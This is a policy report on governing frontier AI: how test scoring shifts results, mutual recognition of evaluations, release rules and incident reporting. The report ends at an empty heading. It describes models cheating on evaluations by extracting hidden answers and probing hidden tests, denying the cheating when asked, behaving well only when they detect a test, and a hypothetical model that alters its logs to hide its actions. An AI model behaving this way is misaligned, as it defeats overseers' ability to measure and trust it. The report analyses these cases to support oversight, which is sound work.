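METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests comprised more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

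GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
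| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. Counting a cheating run as a failure seems fair because the model has not done the task. However, finding a hidden answer takes skill, and a regulator worried about hacking might want to count it. Leaving out those runs avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals.

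The choice of scoring rule affects some models more than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing the rule could greatly change Gemini's score but would barely alter Astra's. Testers also can't rely on models to report their own cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

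Ordinary test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, can also lead two laboratories to report different results for the same model on the same task. If the model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, a laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Which figure is more useful depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

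Models that can detect when they are being tested create a more difficult problem. An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it will in use. A model that detects a test may behave well there and badly elsewhere, or hide an ability that would lead to restrictions. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment.

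Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous tendency, that the test reveals the tendency nine times out of ten, and that a safe model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 percent of the time and then behaves perfectly. The dangerous model will pass 82 percent of the time, and a pass will lower the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

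METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more. Such a model might be better behaved, or it might only have learned to avoid detection. More realistic tasks and records of the model's reasoning can help distinguish the two. But METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This strengthens the case for embedded evaluators and for continued checks after release.

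### A legal pass mark

These problems make a simple pass mark risky. Under a law that required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit if cheating counted as failure and well above it under either of the other methods. Even with METR's usual method, the confidence interval extends to 40 hours, so the model could still be over the limit. A pass mark also gives developers a reason to train for the test.

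A numerical threshold still lets developers know in advance what the law requires, and it makes it harder for officials in different member states to treat similar companies differently. Without one, regulators have more discretion and companies have more room to lobby. The best compromise is probably to use the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. A developer whose model scores above it would have to do more tests and explain why the risk is acceptable, but a score below it would not by itself clear the model. The guidance should set out how cheating will be treated before testing starts, and laboratories should report how the score would change under other methods. To allow for uncertainty, the regulator could compare the upper end of the score's confidence interval with the threshold.

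### Mutual recognition of results

Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every jurisdiction, while letting each state keep its own law. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, approved laboratories on each side can assess telecommunications equipment against the other's requirements. Under a similar pact on frontier models, two governments could accept the same laboratory's findings and still reach different decisions about release.

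The parties would need common protocols that cover tools, numbers of attempts, computing limits and scoring rules as well as tasks, because two results are comparable only if the laboratories used similar methods. The laboratories also need to test the same version of the model. Developers update their products often, so a report from March may not describe the model that customers use in June. A digital fingerprint of the model's parameters would let a regulator check that the tested version is the one on sale, as long as the surrounding software and safeguards are recorded too.

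Accreditation would address the risk that developers choose the least demanding tester. An accrediting body could check each laboratory's staff, security and independence, and periodically have all the laboratories test the same model. A laboratory that repeatedly missed what the others found could lose its accreditation.

Parties would still want a right to retest, because without one they would have to trust foreign laboratories completely. But if that right were unlimited, each government could repeat every test and the pact would save no time. A reasonable rule would allow retesting after a material change to the model, a serious incident or specific evidence that the original test was faulty. The Code's rules on Model Reports could serve as a pattern. They require developers to update a report when the model's capabilities change materially and, for their most capable models, normally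 at least every six months.

Exchanging the evidence securely may be the hardest part. A foreign regulator cannot judge a biological weapons test from a one-page certificate, but the full transcripts could help someone build a weapon. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold dangerous data and successful attack prompts. Parties to a treaty could add a secure facility where cleared staff from other members read the withheld material. They would need common rules on clearance, and some governments might still refuse to share findings that their intelligence services found useful.

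### What the network of institutes has achieved

Governments have begun to build some common evaluation of models without a treaty. In 2024 they set up a network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

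The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. The February test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. A third, larger exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes this exercise, whose results came out in July 2025.

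One group, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, using about 1,500 tasks and nine languages. The best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other, while models in an earlier conversation-based exercise had reached about 99 percent. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The group also used other AI models as judges. These disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases for one model and 28 percent for the other, and were more lenient in most languages. Those error rates are high for a test that might decide whether a company can sell its product.

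A second group, led by the UK, tested models on cyberattacks. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office first ran the same tests with the same settings, then varied the settings. One model became less accurate as they increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The testers had to inspect the transcripts to discover that the models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tests may therefore have understated the models' ability.

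In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, elicitation, record-keeping and ways to make evaluations comparable. It is useful groundwork for common protocols, but it is not binding. The joint exercises studied methods more than the safety of particular products, and they did not commit any member to accept another's result in place of its own.

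### The limits of standards bodies

Governments could ask the established international standards bodies to turn such guidance into formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Their standards are voluntary, but become binding if a law refers to them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the process as slow, with revisions typically every five years, although a committee can start one sooner. The paper argues that a smaller group of like-minded governments could respond faster and would be suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models, but would have less legitimacy with everyone else.

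Researchers at Oxford interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and reached a similar view. The experts valued the international bodies for their reputation, careful procedures and broad membership, but saw problems with participation and adoption, questions that involve value judgements, and the speed and complexity of the technology. The researchers concluded that traditional bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and work with other organisations on newer technical ones. Their case study covered only fairness and bias in language models, but tests for dangerous capabilities change at least as quickly.

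A bloc could use ISO and IEC standards for laboratory management, terminology and report formats. Its own institute, or the network, would be better placed to decide how to score cheating or how many attempts to allow, and could revise those rules after each new generation of models.

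## Conditions for releasing a model

An evaluation can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't stop the developer from selling it. An agreement therefore needs rules on what the developer must do before release and whether an authority can block the release.

### Five release rules, from weakest to strongest

| Rule | What the developer must do before release | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
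| Published safety framework | Publish its own rules linking levels of risk to safeguards | Developer |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the model and hand over its risk assessment | Developer |
| Waiting period | Notify, then hold the model back for a fixed time while the authority examines it | Developer, once the time is up |
| Approval of a safety case | Convince the authority that this particular model is acceptably safe | Authority, model by model |
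| Licence | Obtain and keep permission to develop or release frontier models at all | Authority, which can also suspend the permission |

The most widely accepted rule is that developers publish a safety framework. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found this rule in all of them. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can comply by writing a lenient one. Stricter rules have had less success. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and later state bills left that requirement out.

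OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a compulsory form of the waiting period for the United States. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but it would have no power to approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

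A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to make one. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually require a safety case before a large training run and a separate authorisation before release. If the evidence were insufficient, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

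A licence goes further because a company needs it to operate, regardless of the merits of any single model. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but OpenAI's 2026 proposal does not include it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web reports.

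Ten days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. That may be too strong a description, since the restriction lasted less than three weeks, but the episode shows that a government without a release rule can improvise one. A formal licence would at least have given Anthropic published criteria and a deadline.

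Anthropic (2026) proposes options between a waiting period and approval. Under these options, an agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To protect developers from arbitrary officials, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. But if a bloc adopted the second safeguard, its own testing institute could find a serious danger that the private evaluator had missed and have no power to act on it.

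### What EU developers decide for themselves

EU law combines a safety framework with notification. It sets no waiting period for testing and requires no approval, so the developer decides when to release a model.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires a developer to finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Office could therefore have the framework for only about a week before release, but it will usually have it for longer, because developers must notify the Commission soon after they know that a model will meet the compute threshold. The Model Report, which covers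 the particular model, may not arrive until the day of release.

The Code allows a developer to proceed only if the model's systemic risks are "acceptable", but the developer decides what counts as acceptable. For each main risk, the developer sets measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin, in case the tests missed an ability or users get around a safeguard. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

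In its Model Report, the developer must explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. If the Commission disagrees, it can use its enforcement powers, including ordering the model's withdrawal, but the model may already be on sale by then.

### When the authority misses its deadline

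Any rule that makes developers wait for an authority needs a deadline and a provision for what happens if the authority misses it. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model "without penalty" if CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources.

Khan (2026) objects to this default in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The evaluator can't block a release anyway, so the deadline removes the one remaining obstacle when the evaluator is overloaded. The regime therefore "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids making one government office the censor of every model, and that publicity and liability may be enough for most harms. They are much weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo it.

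Suppose an authority can complete 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 15 models. If the authority's silence counts as consent, three models a year reach customers without a complete evaluation, and a developer that wants to hide a problem can submit its model when the testers are busiest. If silence counts as refusal, the authority has less reason to hurry, the queue grows by three models a year, and safe products wait because the government hired too few people.

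The following timetable is for an invented model, Heron, in a bloc whose authority has 60 days to review a model and can refuse its release. Users can get Heron to give dangerous help with growing a virus, but its developer doesn't know this.

| Day | If silence means consent | If silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits a complete file and gives testers access | Same |
| 7 | Testing starts | Same |
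| 35 | Testers discover that Heron cheated on many tasks and start again with new ones | Same |
| 60 | The deadline passes with the biological tests unfinished | Same |
| 61 | The developer releases Heron | The developer has to keep waiting |
| 75 | Testers find the flaw after customers have had Heron for two weeks | Testers find the flaw before any customer has Heron |
| 76 | The authority seeks Heron's withdrawal while the developer works on a repair | The authority refuses release while the developer works on a repair |
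| 96 | The developer submits the repaired version | Same |
| 103 | Heron passes the new tests and returns to the market | Heron passes the new tests and goes on sale for the first time |

Refusal delays Heron's first sale by six weeks but avoids two weeks of public access to a dangerous model. If Heron had been safe, the testers would have cleared it on day 75, and refusal would have prevented two weeks of sales with no safety benefit.

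Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission. With 21 extra days, the testers would have found Heron's flaw in time. But the law would still have to set a default outcome for day 81 if they had not finished. An extension works best when testing is only slightly late, and it helps little if the authority is permanently short of staff.

The law should also pause the review deadline while the authority waits for information from the developer. Otherwise a developer could gain automatic consent by answering slowly. If a missed deadline instead counts as a refusal, developers need protection too, such as written reasons for any delay and a fast appeal to a court.

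American drug law uses both defaults. A company that applies to test a new drug on people may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for the agency's approval, even if the agency misses its target date. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people under supervision, while general sale can expose millions. A bloc could likewise treat a regulator's silence as consent to a small, supervised release but as refusal of a general one.

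### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence accumulates. The Code lists this among possible safeguards. A developer might at first admit only vetted users and keep the model's parameters private, then add other users if monitoring finds no serious problems.

Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS notes that the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. A developer can also release a model's functions in stages, for example by offering its ordinary abilities to everyone but its strongest cyber tools only to vetted testers.

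Releasing a model's functions in stages lets most customers use it for ordinary work while security specialists use it to look for weaknesses before attackers can do the same. But under the Code, the developer chooses the stages and the early users. A bloc could set in law who qualifies for early access, what evidence allows the next stage, and who checks that evidence. It should also ask for early access for its own hospitals, banks and power companies, because under the US order the developer and the American government choose the trusted partners together, and they may not give priority to foreign operators such as a water company in Portugal.

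Small trials can miss rare failures. If 10,000 independent sessions produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 10 million sessions a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 incidents daily. Early users may also be more careful than the public. Each stage of a release should therefore be large enough to reveal the failures that matter at the next stage, and the developer must be able to reverse each stage.

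### When an update counts as a new release

Developers change their models constantly, so a 60-day review of every change would lead them either to stop improving their products or to save the changes up for a few large releases. But if updates never triggered a review, a developer could get a weak model approved and then turn it into a strong one.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's full risk process applies before a new release and before a significant update. The Code also calls for lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, such as an increase in training compute, a wider group of users or more computing time per answer. Anthropic's proposal has a clearer trigger for publishing a "system card", a public report on a model's tests and risks. A developer would need to publish a new card for the general release of a model that was materially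 more capable in a listed area of risk than any it had released before. It would also need one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

A bloc could use the same two triggers for its release review. The second matters because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters, for example if a developer removes a filter or gives a chatbot new tools, such as the ability to run programs on other computers.

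Each update to a model should be compared with the last version that went through a full review. Suppose the law requires a review for a 10 percent gain on a set of dangerous-capability tests, and a developer releases five updates that each improve the score by 4 percent. If each update is compared only with the one before, none triggers a review, although the final version scores about 22 percent higher (1.04⁵) than the one the authority examined. The third update would trigger a review if it were compared with the reviewed version.

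Updates that only strengthen safeguards should go out immediately. Making a developer wait 60 days to repair a dangerous fault would prolong the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

### Why open weights need a decision beforehand

A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter, suspend a user or switch the model off, but it cannot do this for copies that others download. People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and Khan points out that the developer can no longer observe incidents. The Code requires developers to protect a model's parameters from theft, but this duty ends when they publish the parameters.

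The authority has to decide before a model's weights are published. Its testers should remove the safeguards and retrain the model as a skilled attacker would. If the authority does not respond to a request to publish weights, that should count as a refusal, even if the bloc treats no response as consent for hosted models.

Such a rule can hold back useful work. Researchers and small companies use open-weight models because they can study, adapt and run them without depending on the original developer. If an equally capable model is already available for download, blocking another prevents little harm. The Code similarly exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable open-weight model exists. A bloc could quickly approve models no more capable than those already available and reserve the longer review for those that would give the public a new dangerous ability. Offering hosted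 access for several months before releasing the weights would let the developer find some of the faults while it can still correct them.

### Weighing delay against harm

A review delays every model it covers, while its benefit comes from the few that the authority is right to hold. The net benefit over a year is:

(dangerous models × chance of catching each × harm avoided per model) − (all models × weeks of delay × cost per week) − (safe models wrongly held × extra weeks × cost per week)

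The losses from a week's delay include sales and the benefits customers would have gained from the model, such as faster fixing of security holes. The harm avoided is the expected damage from releasing the model immediately, minus the expected damage from releasing it after it has been repaired.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the rule delays each by four weeks, at a cost of €10 million per model per week. Those delays cost €800 million. The authority also wrongly holds two safe models for another ten weeks, which adds €200 million. One of the 20 models is dangerous, and the authority has a 60 percent chance of catching it. Holding it avoids an average of €2 billion in harm, so the expected benefit is €1.2 billion. Subtracting the €1 billion in delay costs leaves a net benefit of €200 million a year.

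Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption changed | Benefit (€ million) | Cost (€ million) | Net (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,000 | +200 |
| Ordinary delay of two weeks instead of four | 1,200 | 600 | +600 |
| Delay costs €20 million a week | 1,200 | 2,000 | −800 |
| Authority catches the dangerous model 30 percent of the time | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
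| Half the harm occurs anyway because the model is on sale outside the bloc | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
| Harm avoided averages €20 billion | 12,000 | 1,000 | +11,000 |

The rule's net benefit turns negative when the harm avoided falls below about €1.7 billion, and this harm is the hardest figure to estimate. Economists can roughly estimate the cost of delay from sales, but the damage from a dangerous model could range from a few stolen databases to an epidemic. The €2 billion average in the example could come from a 1 percent chance of a €200 billion disaster. A government that puts that chance at 0.1 percent gets an average of €200 million and would conclude that the rule loses €880 million a year. Two governments that disagree only about this chance can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule.

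Sales outside the bloc are a particular problem for a regional agreement because attackers abroad can still use the model against targets in the bloc. The bloc then goes without all of the model's benefits during the delay but avoids only part of the harm, unless its decision also leads the developer to hold the model back elsewhere.

A bloc can increase the net gain by reviewing fewer models. Suppose a quick screening picks the five most capable of the 20, with a 90 percent chance that the dangerous one is among them. If the authority wrongly holds safe models at the same rate as before, the cost falls to €250 million while the expected benefit falls only to €1.08 billion. The net gain rises from €200 million to €830 million, before subtracting the cost of the screening. Screening would also spare many small developers the wait, provided it doesn't miss a small model with an unusual and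 dangerous skill.

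## Incident reporting and the sharing of alerts

Pre-release tests will miss some dangerous faults, and a model can do damage while it is still being tested. A bloc therefore needs to learn of incidents quickly and warn anyone who may be affected next. How well this works depends largely on which events developers have to report and when the time limit for reporting starts.

### What counts as an incident

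Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents". The definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

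The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" in four parts. Two apply only if someone has died or suffered bodily injury, either because an intruder accessed the model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The last applies even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

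The EU and California definitions can treat the same incident differently. If a criminal used a model to write malware that shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the EU definition would cover the incident because the model contributed indirectly to a death. California's probably would not. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic level. If the model had attacked the hospital against its instructions, the developer would have to report the death in California too.

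If a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent but the police arrest him before he makes it, neither law clearly requires a report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines such an event as a "near miss", but developers must report data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. Under that rule, the AI Office might not learn of the arrest until after another user had poisoned someone.

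In the last case, a model in training alters its logs to hide what it has done from its engineers. Nobody outside the laboratory is harmed, so the EU definition does not apply. California's may apply if the model did this outside a test designed to provoke deception and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California therefore covers more dangerous behaviour inside the laboratory than the EU does, although its definition is narrower in most other respects.

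New York nearly adopted a definition that covered all three cases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, its examples included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor then negotiated an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, and that she signed the amendment in March 2026.

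Computer break-ins are a weak point in the EU rules. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. The Code includes a "serious cybersecurity breach", but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in which injured nobody, damaged nothing and exposed no personal data was not a serious incident. The Commission could answer that the break-in harmed property or broke data protection law. Another bloc could avoid the argument by listing unauthorised access to someone else's computers as a reportable event.

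### Why the wording decides enforceability

To penalise a developer for not reporting an event, a regulator must prove that the event met the definition of a reportable incident and that the developer's deadline had passed. Words such as "serious" and "materially" make the first point hard to prove. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism of the vague terms in the EU definition. The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains them only for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. Khan sees the same problem in American cybersecurity law, where a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed a reporting act for critical infrastructure in 2022.

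The event that starts the clock matters just as much. Under New York's original text, a developer had 72 hours from learning of an incident, or of facts that gave it a "reasonable belief" that one had happened. According to the governor's memo on the amended law, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the clock instead starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. A court can decide whether a company's internal messages supported a reasonable belief, but the company itself makes the determination and can postpone its deadline by continuing to investigate. The regulator could accuse it of stalling, but would have to prove that too.

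A bloc would do better to define incidents by events that engineers can observe than by estimates of risk. It could require a report whenever a model, released or not:

- contributes to death, serious injury or serious damage;
- enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission;
- gives a user substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction;
- disables or evades a safeguard on which the developer's safety framework relies.

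This list covers the hospital, the nerve agent and the altered logs. The developer must still interpret words such as "substantial", but no longer has to decide whether catastrophe has become more likely.

The drawback is the number of reports. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and evade a safeguard in one task per million, the developer will have to file about 300 reports a month. Most will concern minor events, and officials could overlook the important ones. The Code partly addresses this by letting developers combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period. A bloc could also ask for urgent reports only when an event has effects outside the laboratory, and for monthly summaries of all other events.

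### Deadlines compared

The main rules give developers anything from a day to just over two weeks.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Voluntary means of showing compliance |
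| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California, S.B. 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| United Kingdom | None | None | Government considering a duty |

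The figures for New York come from the governor's memo and, for imminent threats, from CSIS. The EU deadlines in days come from the Code. The Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay", a phrase that the European Commission repeats in the Code's commitment on incidents. A developer that has not signed the Code therefore has no fixed deadline, though the AI Office could use the Code's deadlines as a guide to what "undue delay" means. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* lists the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days in Article 73 of the Act, but these apply to high-risk AI systems.

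California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and in most cases an event counts as one only after somebody has died or been hurt. The rule helps if more people are in danger, or if a deceptive model poses an immediate threat. It would not require a developer to warn anyone about an escaped model that was about to cause its first injury.

Britain has only a proposal for incident reporting. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October 2026 that the government was working with its cybersecurity centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government is also looking at how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses, possibly through a cybersecurity bill now in the House of Lords. In ITPro's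 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that there is no timetable and no obligation on developers. She adds that a duty might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards.

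### The route of a report

The Code requires a developer to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and companies that build on its model to report problems. Once the developer knows that its model played a part in a serious incident, it must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities.

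The developer can leave gaps in this report if it does not yet have the facts. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Since November 2025 developers have had a standard form for these reports, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes. California and New York ask for much less. IRMI, a publisher on risk management, lists New York's four items, which match California's: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

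The next step, in which the first authority warns others at risk, is the least developed. The Code's chapter on incidents does not oblige a developer to tell the victim, or the AI Office to warn other companies. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity offers a model. If a significant incident affects several member states, the national authority that receives the report must inform the other affected states without undue delay. An agreement on frontier AI could require its central authority to do the same and set a deadline, which the voluntary alert pledges of November 2026 lack.

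The developer should report an incident in two documents. Within 24 hours of suspecting its model, it would send the authority a short alert with the facts defenders need, such as the network addresses the model used and the traces it left behind. The authority would pass this alert to the victim, national cybersecurity teams and other frontier developers. The full report would follow later and stay with the authority, because it may describe a weakness that others could exploit. An early alert will sometimes be wrong, so the form should let the developer state how confident it is and correct the alert later.

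The public is usually the last to hear about incidents. From January 2027, Californian officials must report to the Legislature every year on the incidents they have reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly report can reveal trends but comes too late to help someone whose medical records have leaked. The authority should publish at once if people need to protect themselves, for example by changing a password. If publication would mainly help attackers, the authority could wait until engineers have repaired the fault.

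### Secrecy and self-incrimination

Developers are more likely to report early if they trust the authority to keep their reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Neither rule should prevent an urgent warning, so an agreement needs to state which facts the authority may share without the developer's consent.

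A report filed promptly may also become evidence against the company that filed it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In EU competition law, the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but, since the Court of Justice's *Orkem* judgment of 1989, not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. An incident form could apply the same limit by asking what the model did and leaving the legal conclusions to the regulator.

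A bloc could go further for near misses by protecting developers who report them from penalties. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. The same protection could work for AI developers, provided it covers only prompt and honest reports of events without serious harm. If it covered everything, a careless developer could avoid penalties for serious harm just by reporting it.

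Developers cannot observe what happens to modified copies of open-weight models. The New York memo therefore lets a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified.

### Duplicate reports and whistleblowers

A single attack on a bank can require the AI developer to report to the AI Office and the bank to report to its financial supervisor and, if customer data leaked, to a data protection authority. The Commission has proposed to reduce the overlap for high-risk AI systems. Financial firms that already report computer incidents under sector rules would file a second report under the AI Act only if the incident violated fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The proposal does not cover developers of general-purpose models. In New York,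 the office that administers the RAISE Act will be able to accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

A bloc could let developers file each incident report once, on one form, with the central authority, which would then send each regulator the parts it needs. The authority should keep the victim's report separate from the developer's, because the victim and the developer see different parts of an attack, and a second account lets the authority notice if either has left something out.

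Employees may also know about an incident that their company has not reported. S.B. 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees, or silence them by contract, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or posing a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The New York legislature removed such protection from the RAISE Act, a decision that CSIS calls a missed opportunity. In Britain, the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that former employees told the parliamentary committee that staff face contractual restrictions and financial disincentives against speaking up.

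The EU has a general directive protecting whistleblowers, and CSIS considers the European regime quite strict. But many of the people who would be first to notice an incident work in California. S.B. 53 protects them if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they report to a regulator in Brussels. Although a bloc can accept anonymous tips from abroad, it cannot easily stop an American employer from dismissing the sender. To protect that person, it would have to penalise the developer for retaliation wherever the employee works, or persuade California to protect reports to foreign regulators.

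### Two incidents against the clock

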